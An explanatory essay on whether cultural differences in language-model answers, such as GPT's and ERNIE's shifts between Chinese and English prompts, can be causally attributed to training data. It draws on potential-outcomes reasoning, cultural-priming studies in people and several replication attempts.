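# Can cultural differences in language-model outputs be attributed to training data?

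## What would it mean to say that training data caused a model's cultural behaviour?

Large language models, which run ChatGPT and other chatbots, learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing, called their training data. People wrote most of it, and people in different places write about different things and take different things for granted, so one might expect a model to pick up some of their cultural habits. Researchers often conclude that this has happened when a model answers differently in two languages, or when a Chinese company's model answers differently from an American company's. But these differences alone don't establish that the training data caused them.

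Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, asked OpenAI's GPT the same questions in Chinese and in English. In one, they asked for advice on an insurance company's advertising. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, one candidate slogan began "Your future, your peace of mind" and the other "Your family's future, your promise". GPT leaned towards the family slogan when asked in Chinese and towards the individual one when asked in English.

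Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, quotes two of the researchers as saying that such tendencies "likely reflect" cultural patterns in the training data. But there are other explanations. The Chinese and English prompts may not ask quite the same thing. GPT may treat a request in Chinese as a sign that the customers are Chinese and give the marketing advice it has learned is sound for them, which it could have learned from American business textbooks. OpenAI's later training may have rewarded different styles of answer in the two languages. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, add the structure of the languages, imbalances in the amount of training data, and the way software splits text into pieces before a model processes it.

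Several of these rival explanations also involve training data. For example, an American textbook on Chinese consumers and a Chinese family's blog are both training data. A useful causal claim therefore has to specify which text made the difference, and compared with what.

### How a model is made

Commercial developers publish little about their methods, so an open model makes a better example. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents a model from a group of Swiss universities in unusual detail. Cultural content could enter at every step of the model's development.

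The developers first assemble a *corpus*, the text the model trains on. For Apertus, this came mostly from web crawls and covered 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it in languages other than English. A *tokeniser* then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Apertus vocabulary has 131,072 entries. A sentence in one language may need many more tokens than its translation in another, so a fixed number of tokens can hold less text in the first language. The Apertus team compared four existing tokenisers on 55 languages and chose the one that had the most even token counts across languages for equivalent text.

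The next stage is *pretraining*, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token and the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, to make the right token more probable. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens this way. Most of a model's information about what people say, in any language, comes from this stage.

A pretrained model only continues text. *Post-training* teaches it to behave like an assistant, first through example answers and then through judgements of which answers are better. Apertus trained on roughly four million examples, and the cultural inputs at this stage are hard to separate. For the judgement stage, the team collected candidate answers from Apertus itself and from five other models, two from the American company Meta and three from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the Alibaba models then scored answers to about 73,000 ideologically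 contentious prompts by how well they fitted a "Swiss AI Charter", which draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. One of the Charter's eleven articles concerns support for group decisions. If Apertus gives a group-centred answer, that article could be a cause, but so could anything in the web crawl. The team also recommends using a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, that includes a summary of the Charter.

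Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an American open model, used 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage and 45 billion in post-training, under 1% as much. That ratio is a poor guide to influence, because post-training comes last and works directly on how the model replies. The stages are also not cleanly separated. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training.

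### What researchers measure

Two constructs from cultural psychology recur in this research. *Social orientation* is whether a person gives priority to personal goals (an independent orientation) or to the group's goals (an interdependent orientation). MIT Sloan quotes a typical questionnaire item, "I respect decisions made by my group". The insurance slogans also concern social orientation.

*Cognitive style* is the way a person handles information. *Culture and Attention* contrasts analytic cognition, which focuses on an object, with holistic cognition, which also takes in its context. Researchers test it by asking whether a man in a story behaved badly because of his character (the analytic reading) or his circumstances (the holistic one). They also use syllogisms with absurd conclusions. Dolan's example is that all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and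 therefore cigarettes are healthy. An analytic respondent accepts that the conclusion follows, while a holistic respondent is more inclined to reject it because it is plainly false. Some human research links the two constructs, as *Culture, prefrontal volume, and memory* notes, but they are measured separately, and a change in one need not bring a change in the other.

Psychologists developed these measures for people. Sun and Wang object that a collectivism scale assumes that the respondent has a concept of itself, which a language model lacks. This objection affects how we interpret a score, but the causal question remains, because a pattern of output can have a cause whether or not it reflects an attitude.

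Neither construct is uniform within a country, which is a bigger problem for the causal question. *Historical Sustenance Style and Social Orientations in China* found that Mongolian Chinese participants were more independent than Han Chinese participants, both in their stated beliefs and in how rarely they gave babies common names. It also cites work that found collectivist tendencies in the United States to be strongest in the Deep South. "Chinese text" is therefore a mixture of writing from different groups, and the effect of training on it will depend on which groups wrote it.

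### Two different effects

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment as the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply this *potential outcomes* framework to building models. They write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow if the developer made choice a, and measure the effect of choosing a over a′ as the average of Y(a) − Y(a′).

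Let Y(d, p, s) be a measure of cultural behaviour in the output of a model trained on corpus d with seed s and given prompt p. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The model's design, tokeniser and post-training stay the same. Y could be the percentage of replies that recommend the family slogan, over enough repetitions to average out the randomness in how a chatbot picks its words.

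The *prompt effect* is

Y(d, p1, s) − Y(d, p0, s)

where p1 might be the Chinese request and p0 the English one. Both terms concern the same finished model, so a researcher can observe both: ask in English, clear the conversation, ask in Chinese.

The *training-data effect* is

the average over s of [Y(d1, p, s) − Y(d0, p, s)]

Here the prompt stays fixed and the corpus changes. Two runs on the same corpus with different seeds give somewhat different models, so we average over runs to avoid mistaking a quirk of one run for an effect of the corpus. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on one corpus, so the answers it would have given after the same training on another corpus are a *counterfactual*, an outcome under a treatment that did not occur. *Identification* means showing that the available data still determine the quantity of interest under stated assumptions.

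The training-data explanation of the slogans involves both effects, since cultural content in the corpus is supposed to cause the gap between languages. If it does, the gap should shrink in a model trained without that content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recommends the family slogan in 80% of Chinese replies and 30% of English ones, a prompt effect of 50 points. Developers then retrain it, over several seeds, on a corpus whose Chinese part has the same size and quality but lacks the interdependent content, and the figures become 65% and 30%. The content then accounts for 15 of the 50 points and something else for the other 35, a split that measuring the original gap more precisely could not have revealed.

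The causal claim depends on the choice of comparison corpus, d0. If d0 has no Chinese text at all, the experiment shows only that a model needs Chinese text to answer questions in Chinese. The claim requires a d0 whose Chinese text differs only in its cultural content. It is unclear whether such a corpus could exist, since the topics people choose and the way they address each other are part of the culture.

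Researchers can more easily study a smaller change, such as adding ten thousand documents about family duty and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The result is also an effect of training data, but it differs from the effect of a whole culture's text, and neither can be inferred from the other. If a million other documents already express the same attitude, adding or removing ten thousand may change nothing, even though the million together matter a great deal. But a small, concentrated batch late in training might have an effect out of proportion to its size. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edit training documents and retrain on them. They count a property of the data as a cause only if changing it measurably changes the behaviour. It need not be the only cause, and changing it need not make the behaviour disappear.

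### Why no corpus is a random sample

If texts had been assigned to models at random, comparing the models would be enough to show whether training data caused the differences in their cultural behaviour. In practice, a long series of decisions determines what each model trains on.

The content of training data depends first on who writes. *Which Humans?* (2023) argues that training text does not fully capture the psychological diversity of the world's people. People without internet access contribute little of it, as do people who mostly speak their language and seldom write it. Governments then affect what stays online and what gets repeated. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on research in *Nature* that found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in training data.

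Crawling and filtering further change which text a model is trained on. When the Apertus team removed websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, the corpus lost about 8% of its English tokens but only 4% of those in other languages. The team also dropped the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, but had no toxicity filter for the rest. Its quality filter covered English and 20 other widely used languages, and at first kept roughly the best third of their web text, favouring structured, knowledge-rich pages. For the remaining languages, the team took a random sample. The English part of the corpus is therefore more like a textbook than the English web is, while the part in a small language is a sample of whatever the crawler found. Comparing the values expressed in the two would partly compare different kinds of text. Filters can also change the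 mix of text within a language. Frauen and colleagues warn that toxicity filters may remove dialect text disproportionately, and that English-centred filtering may shift the distribution of topics.

Translation also weakens the link between language and culture. The last pretraining stage of Apertus included parallel texts, such as European Parliament proceedings, and its post-training data included a set of reasoning problems that others had translated into 42 languages. A document in Chinese or Swahili can contain material first written in English.

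### What travels with culture

As a result, cultural content almost never varies alone. Strictly, a *confounder* is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The developer is a clear example, because a company chooses the corpus and also decides how the model should answer delicate questions. Other factors are better described as parts of a *bundled treatment*, because they all change together when English text is replaced with Chinese. Both kinds of factor are rival explanations for a cultural difference, and six come up often.

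Differences between responses in two languages are hard to attribute to culture, because exact translation is difficult and a small shift in meaning can look like a shift in values. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, ratings of emotional perceptiveness differed between Chinese and English prompts. But a back-translation check suggested that the Chinese phrase, *shàn jiě rén yì*, meant consideration for others more than sensitivity to emotion, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the language from that of the wording. Language can also have the opposite effect to other cultural cues. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT rated a friend's depression slightly higher when the message was in English than when it was in Chinese (68.2 against 66.7). But it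 also gave higher ratings when the people described were Chinese speakers in China than when they were English speakers in the United States (68.6 against 66.3). A researcher who used prompt language as a stand-in for culture would have got the direction of the cultural difference wrong.

The volume and quality of text tend to go together. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five models 20 everyday advice questions in six languages. Another model, acting as judge, consistently rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. In its assessments, the cultural setting of the answers also usually followed the language of the question. Jain and Chopra reasonably suspect that the cause is the amount of pretraining text about a culture in a given language, but they did not test this hypothesis by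 varying the text. Because quality and cultural setting changed together, a worse answer may look like a culturally different one.

The topic of the training text matters because people reveal different values when they write about different things. If a corpus contained mostly news in one language and mostly personal forums in another, a model could seem collectivist in the first language simply because news is about governments and institutions. Tokenisation also differs by language for reasons unrelated to values, though it is unclear how much this affects answers to a values questionnaire.

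Even when two models share most of their history, the developer remains a rival explanation to training data for differences between them. Jain and Chopra included two models, Magistral and Sarvam-m, that come from the same Mistral base model. Sarvam-m, which an Indian company adapted for Indian users, did better in English and Hindi, while Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Those differences concern quality, and they arose after the original pretraining. Comparisons between GPT and Baidu's ERNIE are far less controlled, because the two models differ in corpus, design, post-training and the laws their developers must follow.

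### How many models are in the comparison?

Researchers can easily collect thousands of answers from a chatbot, and studies that do so report small margins of error. Those margins are reasonable for estimating the effect of a prompt on a particular model. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, each model answered each measure 100 times per language, which gives good evidence of how those two models behaved on those measures.

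For a training-data effect, however, the unit that receives the treatment is the training run. Each run gets one corpus, and every answer from the resulting model reflects that single assignment. Giving ten thousand prompts to two models still compares only two units, just as a drug trial with one treated and one untreated patient still has two patients after ten thousand blood-pressure readings.

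The arithmetic shows how little the extra prompts help. Suppose a researcher asks n questions of each of two models trained on different corpora. The variance of the difference between their average scores is roughly

2σ_u² + 2σ_e²/n

where σ_e² is the variation between answers from the same model, and σ_u² is the variation between models for reasons other than the corpus. As n grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays where it was. With one model per corpus the researcher cannot even estimate σ_u². Training m models on each corpus, with separate seeds, divides the first term by m, provided nothing except chance separates the two groups. If one company trained all the models in one group and a rival trained all those in the other, the difference between the companies remains however large m becomes. Frauen and colleagues describe the same trap for automated judges that favour long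 answers: more judged examples only refine a biased estimate.

Models are in one respect easier to study than people, because a developer can train the same model again on different text, while nobody can raise the same child once in Chengdu and once in Ohio. The retraining doesn't have to start from the beginning. Nadkarni and colleagues take a saved copy of a partly trained model, edit the next batch of documents, and train on the edited batch instead of the original. This produces a counterfactual model that they can question alongside the real one.

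The obstacles to this experiment are access to training data and money. Outsiders do not have the corpora behind GPT-4 or ERNIE. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for Olmo 3 and copies of the model saved during training. They estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter version cost about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 processors. At that price, twenty runs, ten on each of two corpora, would cost about $55 million, so an experimenter will usually have to use a smaller model or a shorter period of training.

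## What does randomising the prompt show?

Changing a prompt costs far less than retraining a model, and anyone with access to a chatbot can do it. Psychologists have long used a similar shortcut. They can't reassign a person's upbringing, but they can randomise what the person sees before a task, and many have done so to study the influence of culture.

### Cultural priming in people

Oyserman and Lee (2008), in *Does Culture Influence What and How We Think?*, describe the evidence from comparisons between countries as impressively consistent but insufficient to show a causal process. The United States and China differ in political systems, institutions and physical surroundings as well as culture, and any of these could explain a difference in how people think. Comparisons between rival developers' models raise a similar difficulty.

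*Cultural priming* means presenting a cultural cue before a task and measuring how responses change. Ying-yi Hong and colleagues tried it on students in Hong Kong, whom they took to be *bicultural*, meaning familiar enough with both Chinese and Western culture to think in either way. They first reported the experiments in 1997 and developed the approach further in a 2000 paper. As Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) describe the procedure in *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, one group saw eight pictures associated with China, such as the Great Wall and a dragon. Another saw eight American ones, such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty, and a third saw neutral pictures, such as clouds. All three groups then looked at a picture of one fish swimming in front of a school of fish and judged why it was there. Saying that it was leading the others is an internal explanation, because it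 places the cause in the fish itself, whereas saying that the others were chasing it places the cause in its situation.

Students who had seen American pictures rated their confidence in the internal explanation at an average of 7.22 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.74 after neutral pictures and 6.28 after Chinese ones. In a companion experiment, students explained the fish in their own words, and 84% of the answers were internal explanations after American pictures, 72% after neutral ones and 52% after Chinese ones. Psychologists often express such results as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The American and Chinese groups' average ratings differed by 0.94 points, and the standard deviation was about 2.5, so d was 0.38. For the written explanations, d was 0.72.

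Hong told the Illinois News Bureau that comparisons between countries leave people wondering whether differences in demographics or history explain the results. Random assignment makes those explanations less likely, because the groups differ in these ways only by chance. But the original experimenters assigned whole classes to a set of pictures, so chance differences between the groups could be larger than if they had assigned each student separately.

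Oyserman and Lee pooled the experiments that had primed individualism or collectivism. They found moderate average effects on cognition and on "relationality", roughly how people think about their ties to others, and small effects on self-concept and values. In an abstract quoted in Language Log's *How to turn Americans into Asians (or vice versa)*, they concluded that the results support a "situated" account of culture. On this account, how people think depends partly on what their surroundings bring to mind at the time.

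### What the cue is supposed to activate

Random assignment shows that the pictures changed the answers. To conclude that culture changed them, we have to assume that the pictures activated something the students' upbringing had already instilled. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales state this assumption explicitly, drawing on a theory in which a cue affects only people who already have the knowledge it activates. That knowledge must also seem applicable to the task. In a later experiment, Hong and colleagues found a priming effect only when the leading fish was a different colour from the rest, which made the contrast between individual and group obvious.

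Psychologists have seldom tested this assumption directly. *Self-construal priming reconsidered* (Yang and Vignoles, 2023) notes that researchers rarely checked what their cues activated, or whether the same cue works in the same way in different cultures. A short task may also be a poor substitute for years of experience. Magid and colleagues had people work alone or together on tasks designed to recreate features of different kinds of farming. They found no convincing effect on social orientation or cognitive style, but acknowledged that the tasks may have been inadequate.

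Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales did not reproduce the Hong Kong result in any of six experiments, which had 2,671 participants in all. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, and tried the original pictures and newer ones, students and older adults, a fish that stood out from its school, and materials only in English or only in Chinese. The pooled d was about 0.04 on both measures, in the opposite direction to the original and too small to distinguish from zero. In one experiment, participants who had seen Chinese pictures were significantly more confident in the internal explanation.

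Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think the original finding is unlikely to have been a false positive, because other researchers have since found priming effects in Hong Kong. They suggest instead that Hong Kong has changed. Between 1997 and 2021, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who identified as broadly Chinese fell from 31.6% to 8.1%. They also consider whether the pictures have lost their meaning, since young people may not know who Mr. Bean is. They call the social-change explanation speculative, and it shows how hard it is to test the assumption that participants are bicultural. If researchers take a successful experiment as evidence that participants are bicultural and a failed one as evidence that they no longer are, no result can count against the theory. They would need a separate measure of what each participant had absorbed from their upbringing.

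### Lu, Song and Zhang's experiment

Lu and colleagues used the language of the prompt as their cue. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), they predicted that Chinese prompts would produce more interdependent and holistic answers than English prompts. Dolan reports that they tested gpt-4-1106-preview and ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205. The researchers reset the model between responses so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

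The measures came from research on people. Sun and Wang report how many items most of them contain. The circle task covered four kinds of relationship.

| Task | Items | Tendency with Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Three questionnaires on social orientation | 21 | More priority to the group |
| Choosing overlapping circles to represent a person and their associates | 4 | More overlap |
| Explaining behaviour in short stories | 12 | More weight on the situation |
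| Judging valid syllogisms with implausible conclusions | 4 | More rejection of the conclusion |
| Estimating the chance that things will change | 4 | Higher estimates |

For one item in the last task, the models estimated how likely two fighting kindergarteners were to become lovers as adults. Lu and colleagues also examined the wording of the replies. With Chinese prompts, the models more often gave answers that depended on context, and more often gave a range of scores when a single score was requested. GPT and ERNIE both showed the overall pattern.

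Two of the researchers told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". By convention, a d of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, which would make these effects bigger than the one Hong's team found on the fish scale. But the comparison with experiments on people is misleading, because the standard deviation in those experiments reflects how much people differ from one another, whereas here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it gets the same question again. If those answers barely vary, a tiny shift can produce a large d. For example, if a model's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a shift of 0.16 points on a 7-point scale would give a d of 0.8.

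In the advertising test, Lu and colleagues asked GPT for advice instead of giving it a questionnaire. They requested slogan recommendations for products including toothbrushes and insurance. When asked in Chinese, GPT again favoured slogans about the family. This result makes the prompt effect more important in practice, but it is weaker evidence about the model's own tendencies, since GPT may simply have guessed who the customers were.

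In analyses they describe as exploratory, Lu and colleagues then kept the questions in English but added the sentence "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers became more interdependent and more holistic, and closely resembled the answers to Chinese prompts. Sun and Wang argue that this result undermines the claim of an intrinsic tendency. The result also complicates the training-data explanation, because the model could have learned the role from American textbooks. The training text may even include reports of how Chinese and American participants responded to these same measures.

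The researchers' statements about training data vary in strength. The abstract says only that the models were "trained on textual data that are inherently cultural", a weaker claim than the "likely reflect" in Dolan's interview. Zhang went further in MIT Sloan's press release. She pointed out that many people in Singapore and Malaysia use English, while most English training text comes from individualistic countries such as the United States, and warned that Singaporean and Malaysian users might absorb American values from a model. Her argument implies that a model whose English text came mainly from Singapore would give less individualistic answers in English. That may well be right, but the experiment could not test it because each model had only one English corpus.

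### The missing half of the comparison

The design does identify the prompt effect, and in one respect it does so better than an experiment on people. Nobody can see two different sets of pictures first, so psychologists have to compare different people, whereas one model can answer both versions of a question. In the notation used earlier, with the seed left out for brevity, Lu and colleagues estimated

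Y(d1, zh) − Y(d1, en)

where d1 is the corpus on which the model was trained, and zh and en are the Chinese and English versions of the prompt.

Let d0 again be a comparison corpus that differs only in lacking the cultural content. The part of this gap that the content explains is then

[Y(d1, zh) − Y(d1, en)] − [Y(d0, zh) − Y(d0, en)]

Statisticians call this an *interaction* because it measures how much the effect of the prompt language depends on the corpus. Lu and colleagues observed only the first bracket. Observing the second requires a model trained on d0, which they did not have.

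The following example uses invented scores on an interdependence scale from 1 to 7. The first row shows the actual model's scores. The other rows show three ways a model trained without the cultural content might have answered.

| Model | Chinese | English | Gap | Part of the 0.8 gap that the content explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual model | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 | Unknown |
| Without the content, case A | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
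| Without the content, case B | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Without the content, case C | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

In case A, the content explains an eighth of the gap. The rest might come from translation, if the Chinese version of "I respect decisions made by my group" expresses a milder commitment than the English one. In case B, the content explains the whole gap. In case C, it explains none of the gap because it raises the score by the same large amount, 0.4, in both languages. This could happen if the model applied what it learned from Chinese text when it answered in English. The size of the gap therefore doesn't reliably show how much the content affected the model. A researcher who tested only the actual model would record 5.0 and 4.2 in all three cases.

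ERNIE's corpus presumably contains Chinese cultural content too, so its answers give another version of the first bracket, for a different corpus and developer, and do not supply the second. The bilingual audits in the *Nature* research on Chinese state media have the same limitation, which is one reason to combine them with other kinds of evidence.

Experiments on people also need to measure the effect of the same pictures on people who did not grow up with both cultures. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* comes close to doing this. Priming worked on students in mainland China, while older adults, included as a comparison group in which the effect should be absent, showed no sign of biculturalism. Age was not randomly assigned, so something other than exposure to Western culture could explain the difference, such as how familiar each generation was with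 the pictures.

### From the prompt to the corpus

We could get from the first bracket to a claim about training data by assuming that the second bracket is zero, meaning that a model trained without the cultural content would answer the same way in both languages. Researchers can check some parts of this assumption without retraining a model.

The two prompts must ask the same question, and the model must use the rating scale in the same way in both languages. Back-translation can catch some differences in meaning. To check the scale, researchers can include statements that favour self-reliance over the group, such as "I would rather depend on myself than on others". If Chinese prompts raise agreement with these as well as with statements that favour the group, the model tends to agree more in Chinese, whatever the statement says. Researchers can also run a placebo test with questions where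 there is no reason to expect a cultural difference, such as how heavy various objects are. A gap on those questions would suggest that something other than culture affects the ratings.

The shift must also be specific to Chinese. Lu and colleagues tested only two languages, so they could not distinguish an effect of using Chinese from an effect of not using English. If German prompts also moved GPT towards interdependence, Chinese culture would be an unlikely explanation. Testing a third and fourth language would help, especially if researchers predicted the order of the scores in advance.

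The assumption also requires that non-cultural features of the Chinese text, such as its volume and mix of topics, do not create a gap of their own, and that post-training does not either. These requirements are harder to check from outside because the training text and post-training are fixed in the finished model, so changing the prompt cannot show what would happen without them.

Finally, even if all of this holds, the content could have come from Chinese writers or from Americans writing about the Chinese. The cultural-prompt test can't distinguish these sources, because in either case we would expect an instruction to play a Chinese person to shift the English answers. Removing the Chinese writers' text would give a different version of d0 than removing the American writers' text, and possibly different results.

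Even so, the experiment is evidence for the training-data explanation, because Lu and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect and could have been wrong. If GPT had answered alike in both languages, or had been more individualistic in Chinese, it would have been hard to argue that Chinese text had given it interdependent habits that show up when it answers in Chinese. A null result would not, however, have ruled out an influence on both languages, as in case C, that happened to leave no gap between them.

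The combination of tasks also counts against some rival explanations. A general tendency to agree in Chinese would raise the questionnaire scores, but it should also make the model accept more syllogisms, and the model accepted fewer. A mistranslation could affect one questionnaire, but it would not easily explain the choice of circles as well. There is no obvious reason why tokenisation would shift the results of all the tasks in the predicted directions. GPT might reject valid arguments because it reasons less well in Chinese, but this is less plausible for ERNIE, which the Chinese company Baidu built. OpenAI's post-training cannot explain ERNIE's answers, though Baidu's could have had a similar effect.

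How strongly the result supports one explanation depends on the alternative. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that attitudes learned from Chinese writers would produce this pattern of results 90% of the time, and translation problems alone only 10% of the time. Seeing the pattern would then multiply the odds of the first explanation over the second by nine. But if descriptions of Chinese people in English textbooks would produce the pattern 80% of the time, the odds of the first explanation over this one would rise by only an eighth. Priming is therefore good at ruling out accidents of wording but poor at distinguishing between sources of cultural knowledge. The argument against accidents of wording also depends on a consistent pattern across tasks, which Sun and Wang did not find when they tested eight models on a larger set of items.

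## Do prompt-language effects hold up when models, items and conditions change?

Lu and colleagues based their findings on two models and about 45 test items. Other researchers have since tried newer models, new items and more languages. Answers still often change with the language of the prompt, but the changes tend to be small, and some go against the cultural prediction.

### A replication with eight models

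Sun and Wang tested four models from American companies and four from Chinese ones, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Lu and colleagues had not released their items or prompts, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, drawing on the psychology papers that the original study cited. Each of their four main experiments had 30 to 60 items per language. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0 and required the models to give a reason for every answer.

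Prompt language made almost no difference on average across the eight models. In the first experiment, the models estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely a situation was to improve, and their average answers in Chinese and English differed by 0.005. Adding a sentence saying that people often grow and change raised the estimates by 0.165, so the task could detect an effect. In another experiment, the models used a seven-point scale to predict how relationships would develop, and the averages in the two languages differed by 0.004 points. None of the models showed a significant language effect on the syllogisms.

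Prompt language did affect some individual models. Sun and Wang report seven effects significant at the 5% level out of 32 combinations of model and experiment, where chance would produce one or two. But these effects did not form a pattern. When predicting relationships, GPT gave estimates 0.23 points higher in Chinese, while Kimi, a Chinese model, gave estimates 0.30 points lower. The largest effect was on Qwen, whose ratings of explanations for behaviour rose by 0.57 points in Chinese (d = 0.54), while GPT's and ERNIE's ratings on that task fell slightly. In the circle task, only ERNIE's choices changed, but that task had just four items.

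Sun and Wang conclude that the original findings were fragile artefacts of particular models and tasks, but they did not repeat the original experiment exactly, and some of their changes could have removed a real effect. Their sample instructions tell the model not to assume unstated details such as cultural background, and to give a neutral rating of 4 if the scenario says too little. If Chinese prompts work by leading a model to assume a Chinese setting, these instructions would block the effect. Their outline of the attribution experiment also mentions an instruction to respond as an "average Chinese person". If they used it in both languages, it would have narrowed the gap, since Lu and colleagues found that a similar sentence made English answers resemble Chinese ones.

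The items also measured somewhat different things. The first experiment was meant to replace Lu and colleagues' three questionnaires on social orientation, but its published example, about whether two people in conflict will get on better in future, tests expectations of change more than loyalty to a group. The new syllogisms varied in how well they fitted collectivist values, whereas the original ones had valid but implausible conclusions.

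Because the models, items and instructions all changed together, we can't tell which made the original effect disappear. Running the new items on the original models, with the original instructions, would help separate these explanations.

Sun and Wang sent their criticisms to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. They quote the journal as replying, "we do not believe that it provides further clarification around the original study". The journal added that the comment did not challenge the study's conclusions enough to publish. That editorial decision does not refute their data, which are good evidence that switching to Chinese does not reliably make a model more collectivist, but weaker evidence that the two original models never showed the effect.

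### Varying the developer as well as the language

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave American and Chinese models eight tasks in both English and Chinese. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 answered questions and interpreted pictures, while DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 drew pictures. They collected 100 responses per task for each combination of developer and language. They chose tasks on which psychologists had already compared East Asians with North Americans, so they could predict the direction of each effect.

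The table gives average scores by prompt language, with the two developers combined.

| Measure | Prediction for Chinese prompts | Chinese | English | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a drawn landscape | More | 10.71 | 8.91 | As predicted |
| Height of the horizon | Higher | 523 | 530 | No clear difference |
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | More | 10.06 | 10.90 | Opposite |
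| Blaming an individual for a problem at work | Less | 4.68 | 4.74 | As predicted |
| Blaming the group or situation | More | 3.05 | 2.93 | As predicted |
| Pairing things by relationship instead of category | More | 7.10 | 7.04 | No clear difference |
| Preferring to be the person with the bigger smile | Less | 0.65 | 0.73 | As predicted |
| Wanting to feel excited and similar states | Less | 4.12 | 4.52 | As predicted |
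| Wanting to feel calm and similar states | More | 4.72 | 4.93 | Opposite |
| Words for excited states in an ideal life | Fewer | 0.44 | 1.50 | As predicted |
| Words for calm states in an ideal life | More | 1.90 | 2.83 | Opposite |

The models also drew scenes of success and failure. None of the four measures of emotion in those drawings changed with the prompt language in the way expected from the human research.

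English prompts raised the scores for both excitement and calm. An American preference for excitement could explain the first increase, but the cultural explanation did not predict the second. A simpler explanation is that the models gave higher ratings and used more emotional words in English. Studies should therefore measure both feelings, because the increase in excitement alone would look like a cultural effect. When ERNIE was asked in English how often it would ideally feel calm, it gave the maximum rating in all 100 responses, so a stronger preference could not have shown up.

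The null result for pairing comes from two large effects of about equal size that cancelled out. In this task, a model chose which two of three things belonged together, such as a seagull and the sky (a relationship) or a seagull and a dog (a category). ERNIE's relationship score was 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the opposite of the prediction. Since each model contributed half of the responses, the averages in the table imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, as predicted. Sun and Wang's averages over eight models could hide similar differences, so their results for individual models matter.

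The reversal in ERNIE is some evidence against the idea that training on more Chinese text makes a model think more holistically in Chinese. It doesn't refute the idea, because Baidu's post-training could also have changed the answers.

### Separating language from nationality

A prompt in Hindi also suggests that the user is Indian, and a model might adjust its advice for that reason alone. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the user's apparent nationality. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a job offer abroad for someone with ageing parents. The prompts represented users from ten countries, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India", which he calls a country label.

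Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). These are the averages over the three models that gave the advice.

| Language of the prompt | Country label | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | 4.23 |
| User's own language | No | 3.94 |
| User's own language | Yes | 3.74 |
| English | Yes | 3.71 |

To isolate the effect of language, we have to compare the two versions with a country label, because the stated nationality is then the same in both. For an Indian user, the effect is

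Y(d1, Hindi with label) − Y(d1, English with label)

where d1 is again the corpus on which the model was trained.

Across all countries and models, this difference averaged only 0.03 points. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the user's own language, whereas Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, but this was not statistically significant. The evidence for the Claude and Gemini effects is also modest, since neither p-value (0.017 and 0.034, respectively) stays below 0.05 after a standard correction for testing three models. Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4 as responding to the label and not to the language, but its language effect was close enough to Gemini's that the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

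Without a label giving the user's location, switching from English to the user's own language lowered the average score by 0.29 points, a much larger effect than with the label. This fits the idea that the models mainly used the language as a clue to the user's country, and that the clue was unnecessary once the user had stated the country. A model that works this way must have learned something about Indian users, but it could have learned that from text in any language.

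The results for individual countries also count against a simple cultural explanation. With a label, the average score for Chinese users was 3.50 in both Mandarin and English. Compared with English prompts, Hindi prompts lowered the score by 0.12 points and German prompts lowered it by 0.25, so the shift in Hindi is not good evidence of a specifically Asian influence.

Labels had larger effects than language. In English, adding a label made the advice more collectivist, with a d of 0.55 for Claude, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 1.21 for Gemini. Switching to the user's own language without a label produced d values of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.75, respectively. The estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for Claude's label effect includes zero.

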